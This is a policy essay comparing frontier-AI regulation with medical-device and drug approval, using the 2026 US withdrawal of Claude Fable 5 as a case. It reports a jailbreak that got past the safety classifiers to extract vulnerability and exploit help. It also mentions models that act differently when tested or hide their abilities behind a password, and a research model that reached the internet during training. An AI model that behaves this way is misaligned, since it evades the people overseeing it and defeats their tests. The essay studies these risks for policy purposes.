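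The AI Office could keep the rules flexible without relying on self-certification. It could let companies keep choosing up-to-date methods but repeat some of their tests itself, on the same model and without telling the company in advance which ones. If the Office's results were much worse than those in the model report, it would have grounds to demand changes. This would answer much of the criticism, and the Office wouldn't have to wait for a harmonised standard.

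In one narrow case, the omnibus already stops a developer from seeking out a lenient examiner. When a developer builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside assessment, it must apply to the Commission, which selects a notified body to act on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays for the assessment.

Repeating tests on frontier models would take skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. The omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but doesn't give a figure.

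## The US review order and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its government intervened twice in the release of frontier models in June 2026. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to place mandatory restrictions on two models that Anthropic had just released, and the company switched both off for everyone for almost three weeks. The government published no standard in either case for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

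### Executive Order 14409

The order's section on frontier models gave several departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

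Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period in an earlier draft was 90 days.

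The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe this as a preview before public release. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could get it much more than 30 days after the government first sees it.

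The order adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from turning the framework into a licence, but an agency can still use its powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department soon did.

The order describes only the start of what device law would consider an approval process. The NSA's threshold should sort models by risk better than the EU's count of training calculations because it is based on tests of what a model can do. But the order doesn't specify what should happen if a model does badly in the government's tests. It sets no pass mark and requires neither a final decision nor any weighing of the model's benefits. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

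Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. But a developer can't design a model to meet a threshold it hasn't seen, whereas Edwards could test its heart valve against ISO 5840 long before applying to the FDA. The government could publish a description of the threshold and the procedure while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do.

### From release to withdrawal

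Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside companies and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

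The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

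The concern was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities, and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

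A 30-day preview might not have prevented any of this. Testers had already worked on the safeguards for weeks, and a model with hundreds of millions of users gets far more scrutiny than any group of testers can give it. Premarket device trials miss many faults for the same reason.

### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic argues that the technique gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It says that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

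If this is right, the restriction did little to protect anyone from the reported technique, because a foreign spy could have used Kimi instead. Withdrawing a product prevents only the harm that people could not cause with other products already available.

But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and its tests covered only what was in the Amazon report, not what someone might get from Fable 5 by developing the technique further. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. An official could reasonably worry that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. According to Anthropic, by 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

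The government gave its reasons in less detail. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July, saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

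Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with a CAISI assessment alarming enough to justify the restriction, though even very strong safeguards might not be enough for such a capable model. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the government has not published its evaluation. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

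More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They are qualified to judge how dangerous such a technique is, but it isn't clear how many had seen the Amazon report. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this technique, although the government may have known of something worse without saying so.

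### What the new filter costs

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

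Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives ten million coding requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If the filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one.

Each mistake does little harm if Opus 4.8 gives a good enough answer. But by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit, so someone whose request the filter blocks may get much the same help from the older model. The filter is more useful if it also makes wider jailbreaks harder to find.

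The FDA would want to know the false-positive and false-negative rates before accepting a fix like this for a medical device. Nothing public indicates that the Commerce Department weighed the drawbacks for ordinary users.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute arose partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale for this, with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

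| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps with only a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

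On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. The company did not publish scores for the other two.

The June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the scores. Adding them would be a mistake, because a broad, easy and well-known jailbreak could get a high total even if it didn't let people do anything new. Discoverability also matters less when the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has the resources to search for a technique that few people know.

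The FDA classifies recalls by the harm a faulty device is likely to cause, whereas Anthropic's four criteria grade the attack technique. A regulator would still have to estimate how many people an attack could hurt and how much users would lose if the model were withdrawn. Under the proposal, developers would use the scale to decide how fast to respond. The scale would have prevented the June dispute only if the Commerce Department had agreed beforehand what score justified withdrawing a model.

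### Comparison with a device recall

Most device recalls are the manufacturer's decision. Anthropic might also have withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to do so, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The closer comparison is an FDA-ordered recall, which is rare. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It then orders the company to stop distributing the device and to warn its users. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, and the FDA can order a full recall only after offering one. If the grounds for the order prove inadequate, the FDA must cancel it.

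| | Recall ordered by the FDA | Withdrawal of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A reported bypass; the letter cited possible military intelligence use |
| Evidence | A formal finding by the agency | Unpublished; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| Authority | A power written for medical devices | Export law, in a use without precedent |
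| Appeal | Informal hearing within ten days | Private talks with officials |
| Remedy | Repair, replacement or removal of the device | A new filter and promises about future conduct |

The legal authority was especially doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. Kessler said other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but covered foreign nationals from every country.

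It is also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count, but only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. Users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or source code. The export bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

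The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal its abilities, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to software that a company distributes in a form only computers can read. Skilled engineers can sometimes work out the source code from such software, but the rules still don't treat giving it to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

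The remedy also went further than a medical device recall, which doesn't normally require the manufacturer to make commitments about future products. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

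Still, the government was right not to wait for victims. The FDA had received 679 reports about the Sprint Fidelis wire before its recall, but a regulator of frontier models might act too late if it waits for a successful attack on a power grid. When the possible harm is severe, weak evidence can justify a short suspension but not an indefinite one, so the government should have to present its evidence at a hearing within days or lift the suspension. The FDA's procedure already works roughly like this.

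### Recalling hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it hosts the model. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and those servers process every query. Once access to the model on those servers is shut off, nobody can use it, and there is nothing to collect from customers. Anthropic can make a correction just as quickly by adding a filter on the servers, which reaches every user at the same time.

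This makes a mistaken withdrawal very disruptive. Many companies build hosted models into their own products, and some products switch to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check sales platforms, coding tools and any other system that might send requests to either model. Some companies may not have known they depended on Fable 5 until it stopped working.

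No government can withdraw published weights this way, because people run copies on their own computers. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 people would still have copies they could share. Nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded a model, as hospitals usually do for patients with a particular hip implant.

Corrections don't reach these copies either. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems that check the model's inputs and outputs, so someone running published weights can leave such filters out. Users can also retrain the weights to remove any caution the developer built in. Almost all useful testing of a model with published weights therefore has to happen before release.

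Export law doesn't solve this problem. Sending unpublished weights abroad probably counts as exporting technology, unlike answering questions on a server. But the export rules exempt published software that is widely available, so they may not cover weights once anyone can download them.

Even so, the framework under the June order reportedly exempts models with published weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. Two people at a White House meeting in August said the exemption applies for now, according to the Yicai article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

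The exemption for open models makes a difference only when one is powerful enough to cross the capability threshold, which is when a check before release would matter most. Supporters of open models have real arguments. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia say these models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and many of the developers are in China and unlikely to give the NSA a preview. Open models were also less capable than the best American ones in August, but a threshold based on capability would leave out weaker models anyway. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the distinction could become harder to defend as open models catch up.

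### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, but the White House declined to release it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). One official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

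The next day, officials went through the framework with staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that the order doesn't require publication. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could.

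This secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A new company whose model might cross the threshold can't plan for the review because it hasn't seen the terms.

Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It wanted the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published a letter on 9 September in which a coalition of advocates also urged the president to release the framework.

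The government then handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the pages revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the White House's cyber office had refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

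In the American AI review, both the rules and the evidence are secret. Under Europe's 1993 medical device directive, the clinical evidence was also secret, but the requirements were public.

### Is it licensing in practice?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the current arrangement is in some ways worse. The FDA works under a law passed by Congress, must decide on technical grounds and gives companies some predictability, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private under unannounced rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes the system as de facto licensing.

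Kessler gave the best evidence for this view when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. A company that expects a penalty for declining has little choice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, similarly told Yicai that companies could not refuse to cooperate once the White House decided that a model threatened national security.

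OpenAI's experience fits this description. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The Fable 5 case provides little evidence about how reviews under the framework work, because it happened seven weeks before the framework was finished. Cato argues that the case shows what happens to companies that don't submit to testing, but Anthropic had given the government access before release, and the model was still withdrawn three days after launch.

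An AI developer that completes the voluntary review gets no protection comparable to a licence. A device maker with premarket approval, by contrast, has a written decision with reasons and conditions, and the FDA must follow a set procedure to withdraw the approval. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Several proposals would license frontier models by statute.

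The lack of published reasons also makes it impossible to rule out political motives. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute doesn't prove the June restriction was retaliation, but a published technical finding would have let outside experts judge whether the Commerce Department would have treated another company the same way.

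The White House has since continued to prefer agreements with companies. On 29 September it announced another executive order on AI and an industry accord, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as continuing self-regulation.

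## Proposals to license frontier models as the FDA licenses drugs

A licensing law would make the voluntary American review mandatory. No developer could release a frontier model until a regulator had examined the evidence and approved the release. Supporters usually cite the FDA's approval of new drugs, which works much like premarket approval for devices.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, called for FDA-style approval of AI in a podcast interview on 6 October 2026. He said that convincing the FDA to approve a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators. Hinton does not expect AI development to stop, but he wants developers to have to show that a model is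 safe rather than leave the public to discover that it isn't.

Earlier in the year, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Castro reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. In June, Order 14409 ruled out a mandatory licence.

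### Testing combined with a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the FDA's system, which they call approval regulation, could work for frontier models. Under this system, a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

Mandatory testing and a regulator's power to block release are each much weaker without the other. The EU requires developers to test their most powerful models, but developers can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the results. A company tests more when a regulator can block its product and demands more evidence than the company would have gathered on its own. A company that plans further products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

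This definition of approval regulation doesn't mention benefits, so it covers more than risk-benefit approval. An agency that considers only whether an aircraft is safe to fly also combines testing with a veto.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help the system work for drugs, most of which frontier models meet only partly.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
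| Known companies | The company that files the application | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, in many patients | Few agreed measures, and some harms that have never happened |
| Testing that outsiders can see | Registered trials in hospitals | Tests mostly inside the company |
| Development that outsiders can see | Hard to sell a drug secretly | Large training runs leave traces, but later changes may not |
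| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Still developing |

The first condition matters because a regulator has to know what it has approved. A company can train a finished model further on a small set of data, or connect it to software that lets it use new tools. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Changes to the product also make evidence harder to combine. Thousands of patients with the same hip implant provide evidence about that implant, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about a modified version.

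The lack of usable probabilities is a deeper problem. The FDA knows that many drugs can damage the liver, and researchers can estimate how often a particular one does. For some AI risks, people can describe the harm but have no sound way to estimate its probability. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn during training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

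Hinton seems to agree about the probabilities. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports his view that the risk of losing control of AI is significant and that experts are guessing at the odds. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means the regulator Hinton wants would have to guess at the odds too.

AI risks can also spread beyond the people who choose to use a product. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a model that fails its tests can still cause harm if someone steals it or a less careful company builds something similar. Harm can also cross borders, so Carpenter and Ezell think countries need to coordinate their rules more for AI than for drugs.

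### How Carpenter and Ezell think it could work

Carpenter and Ezell see the two main obstacles to licensing as enforcing the rules and testing for catastrophic risks that have no established warning signs, but they do not conclude that licensing is impossible. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, while researchers improve the tests.

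American drug law developed in stages. A 1906 act let the government remove dangerous drugs only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and later became stricter, so competition between countries does not always weaken the rules.

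Some of the FDA's lessons came from disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI, describes the one that led to the 1938 drug law. A company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Inspectors then tracked down the remaining bottles.

A regulator can learn from such a disaster because it ends, but Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks could create conditions "from which it is hard to escape". Starting with lighter rules is therefore reasonable for limited, visible harms, but it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe.

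### A gate before training and another before release

*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft in the United States. Its imagined Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

A developer would first need permission to train the model. Its application would describe the design, the data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer would also have to forecast how capable the model would be at set points during training. It would have a reason to forecast honestly, because it might have to pause training if the model exceeded the forecast, and would pay for protection it didn't need if the forecast was too high.

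During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The developer would run the tests once training was complete, and the agency would check them. If the model passed, the agency would specify in writing where and how the developer could deploy it. Any other deployment would be illegal. The agency would then continue to monitor the model through inspections, incident reports and new tests.

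This kind of plan is closer to conformity assessment by a public examiner than to the FDA review its supporters compare it to. The agency would check a model against a list of requirements without assessing its benefits.

*Certified Safe* chose the FAA partly for its safety record, which it reports as two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* itself reports that Boeing had obtained an exemption from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, so even a good procedure can fail when the examiner depends on the company for information.

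### The five hardest problems

*Certified Safe* grades a dozen practical problems and considers five of them serious enough to prevent the system from working without much more research.

First, a developer could secretly give its own engineers a copy of a newly trained model, or get one version approved and sell another. Developers can also train a model to hide its abilities unless a user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee eventually told regulators the truth, so *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

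Conformity-based approval also depends on a complete list of requirements. The FAA has thousands of conditions for passenger aircraft, but it can draw on engineers' experience of many aircraft failures. Without comparable experience, a list for AI could miss a new danger, or two dangers that are tolerable separately but serious in combination.

Even with a complete list of requirements, the developer would need a reliable test for each one. FAA rules limit the expected casualties from certain hazards of a commercial rocket launch to 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. No established method can produce a comparable estimate for a frontier model.

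The fourth problem is that a threshold based on computing power soon becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the combined effect is:

2^(48/8) × 2^(48/24) = 64 × 4 = 256

A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would therefore cost about $590,000 in 2028 at the same level of performance. *Certified Safe* cites a similar forecast of $1 million. If the agency kept its threshold fixed, it would miss dangerous models that needed less computing, but lowering it would mean examining many more developers. The agency can't use a capability test like the NSA's to decide who needs permission to train, because the model doesn't exist yet.

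The fifth problem is that regulation could slow American companies so much that foreign rivals overtake them. How serious this problem is depends on the other four. A fast, reliable test would slow companies very little, but an agency without reliable tests would probably keep asking for more evidence, as notified bodies do under Europe's 2017 device regulation.

### What a risk-benefit decision needs

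Even if it had enough staff and every developer were honest, the regulator would need some basic information to weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA did for the SAPIEN valve.

| | SAPIEN heart valve | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Replacing a narrowed aortic valve | Almost any task that people can describe |
| Population | Patients too ill for open surgery | Users and anyone their use affects |
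| Comparator | Standard care | No AI, an older model or a rival's model |
| Outcome | Deaths and strokes after a year | No agreed measure of benefit or harm |

The intended use of a medical product largely determines whom researchers study, what they compare them with and which outcomes they count, but a general assistant has no specific intended use to guide these choices.

The people who benefit from a model may also differ from those it harms. A heart patient can accept a risk of stroke for a better chance of survival, but the victim of a cyberattack aided by the model gets nothing in return for the risk. Ordinary products can have this problem too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes the organisations that buy an AI system, such as employers, from the people they use it on, such as job applicants.

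The choice of comparator can determine the result. A new model might add a large risk compared with no AI, but almost none compared with a rival that people can already use. If the regulator always compared new models with the newest rival, it could approve a long series of small increases in risk, much as small differences accumulated along the ASR hip's chain of predicate devices.

Outcomes are the hardest part of drug licensing to apply to frontier models. The FDA sometimes accepts a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of survival. A substitute is useful only if it predicts that outcome. Scores on AI tests are substitutes too, but nobody has followed enough models to learn how well the scores predict serious harm.

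Suppose a model would bring its users $50 billion of benefits in a year, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. On these figures alone, releasing the model is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe that year is below 1%. An expert who puts the chance at 0.01% would expect a loss of $500 million and approve the model, while one who puts it at 10% would expect a loss of $500 billion and refuse.

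More testing would not settle this the way a clinical trial can settle a dispute about strokes. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 1% would therefore take about 300 years of use without one. A regulator could combine the years of use of several models, but models with similar designs and training would not be independent.

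### Approving narrower uses

One response is to approve applications instead of models. AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, concludes that the FDA's approach translates best to products with a specific use, though it doesn't take a position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

Specific applications have most of what a risk-benefit assessment needs and a general-purpose model lacks. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, has a purpose and a population, and researchers can compare its choices with those of human recruiters. AI Now also wants companies to provide evidence that their products work, not only that they are safe. It notes that much of what companies know about drugs comes from research the FDA required. Requiring similar research on AI could show that some products have too little benefit to justify even a small risk.

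Approving a model for particular uses does little about dangers that come from the model itself. A model approved for tutoring may still be able to find weaknesses in software, and filters block other uses only imperfectly, as the Fable 5 case showed. Doctors who prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose at least have medical training and a licence to lose, while most people who find a new use for a chatbot have no such training or licence.

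The number of uses is also a problem for licensing general-purpose models. Over about three decades, the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, all of them in medicine. A general assistant can switch between medicine, law and programming within one conversation, which is partly why people buy it. Limiting it to a list of approved uses would remove much of its value.

Approving applications is therefore sensible for products such as hiring tools, but it leaves the underlying model unexamined. AI Now would require at least clear documentation for such models, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide than the FDA because it deals with risks to a whole system. Financial regulators can also overlook the scenario that matters most, as the failed stress tests before 2008 showed.

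### Judging risk alone

Another response is to ignore benefits. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" implies doing so, and *Certified Safe* would ignore them in practice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, each of which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards.

A regulator that ignored benefits would not have to add up the value of every use of a model. The FAA works this way and lets airlines decide whether a new aircraft is useful. It can do so because engineers have good measures of an aircraft's risks, and ignoring benefits would not give AI regulators such measures.

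The regulator would also have to decide how much risk to allow. No one can prove a frontier model completely safe, and the SAPIEN valve would have failed a test that considered only strokes. Any limit above zero depends on what people would gain by accepting the risk. *Certified Safe* mentions that some other industries require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Deciding what is practicable means considering cost, so the regulator would still have to weigh benefits.

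Legislators could still weigh the general benefits of AI once, in public, when they set the limit. The regulator would then only have to decide whether each model was within it.

This could work for some specific dangers. To learn whether a model helps beginners plan a biological attack, researchers can give one group the model and another only the internet, and compare the groups' plans. *Certified Safe* cites early studies of this question by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. Such a study has a population, a comparator and an outcome, which an overall judgement of the model lacks. A good result would not rule out other dangers, and the plans are only a proxy for actual attacks.

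The FDA's combination of required tests and the power to refuse approval is therefore the part of its system that transfers best to frontier models. Its weighing of benefits against risks transfers much less well. Without that weighing, a licence becomes a conformity assessment in which a public agency makes the final decision and the developer cannot choose its examiner.

### Delay, capture and political pressure

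Daniel Castro, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objects that a licence would slow innovation. Developers often work in cycles of months, whereas the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. This comparison overstates the likely delay because building and flying a prototype takes much of that time, and under *Certified Safe*'s plan the regulator would do part of its work while the model was still in training.

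But developers have begun releasing models faster since that plan appeared. In 2024 *Certified Safe* assumed a new generation every one to two years. OpenAI published an assessment of its Astra model on 1 September 2026 and by early October was already discussing the weaknesses of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. If the regulator spent six months on each version, users would still have the previous model while they waited, but they would always be using an outdated one. The regulator could instead examine only major versions, but it could then miss a dangerous update.

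Some delays are also worthwhile. IT之家 reports that OpenAI put its latest model on hold after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. A licensing agency could require every developer to run such tests and stop a release if the developer ignored the results.

Castro also argues that foreign developers would continue while American ones waited. A licence could cover every model on sale in the United States, including foreign ones, as the EU's rules do in Europe. It could not stop people from downloading published weights from abroad, a limit that applies to any national rule.

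Large companies might come to control the regulator, which economists call capture. According to *Certified Safe*, user fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for medical product safety in 2024. AI Now says the companies that pay these fees gain influence over the agency because it has to submit its budgets to them regularly. AI Now also asks whether a licensing scheme of the kind Microsoft lobbied for would favour established companies. If an approval cost a billion dollars, the figure Hinton gives, a small developer could not afford one.

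Congress could reduce this influence by setting the fees itself and charging the same whether or not a model passed. Small developers could pay less. Doing without a licence does not solve the problem, since the secret voluntary framework also favours large companies.

Castro's strongest objection is that approval would become political. He notes that the government could have put far more pressure on Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon if it had been able to hold up all of the company's frontier models. But the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on Anthropic a few weeks later even without a licensing system.

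A licensing law could require published reasons, fixed deadlines and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. But it would give a hostile administration a chance to interfere with every release. Whether licensing would ease or worsen political pressure therefore depends on how independent the agency is and whether courts can overrule it quickly.

Castro's remaining objection is about free speech. He considers models closer to publications than to drugs, and American law has long rejected requiring government approval for publications. The comparison is reasonable for a model that only writes text, but weaker for one that can break into a computer system without help. AI Now also expects First Amendment challenges, and suggests that controlling sales might be legally safer than controlling marketing. Castro would rather give CAISI more money for testing and fix insecure software.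 Both would be useful with or without a licence, but testing alone would not let anyone stop a dangerous release.

### Risks before release

Even a well-designed licence might come too late if it applied only at release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development for any model that reached the company's "Critical" level of capability, even if the company had no plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

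Later that month, a different precaution failed and a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A regulator that reviews a model only when its developer applies to release it would have had no part in this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company has since moved frontier training to environments without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving an order. This manual halt limits the damage only if someone has already noticed the problem.

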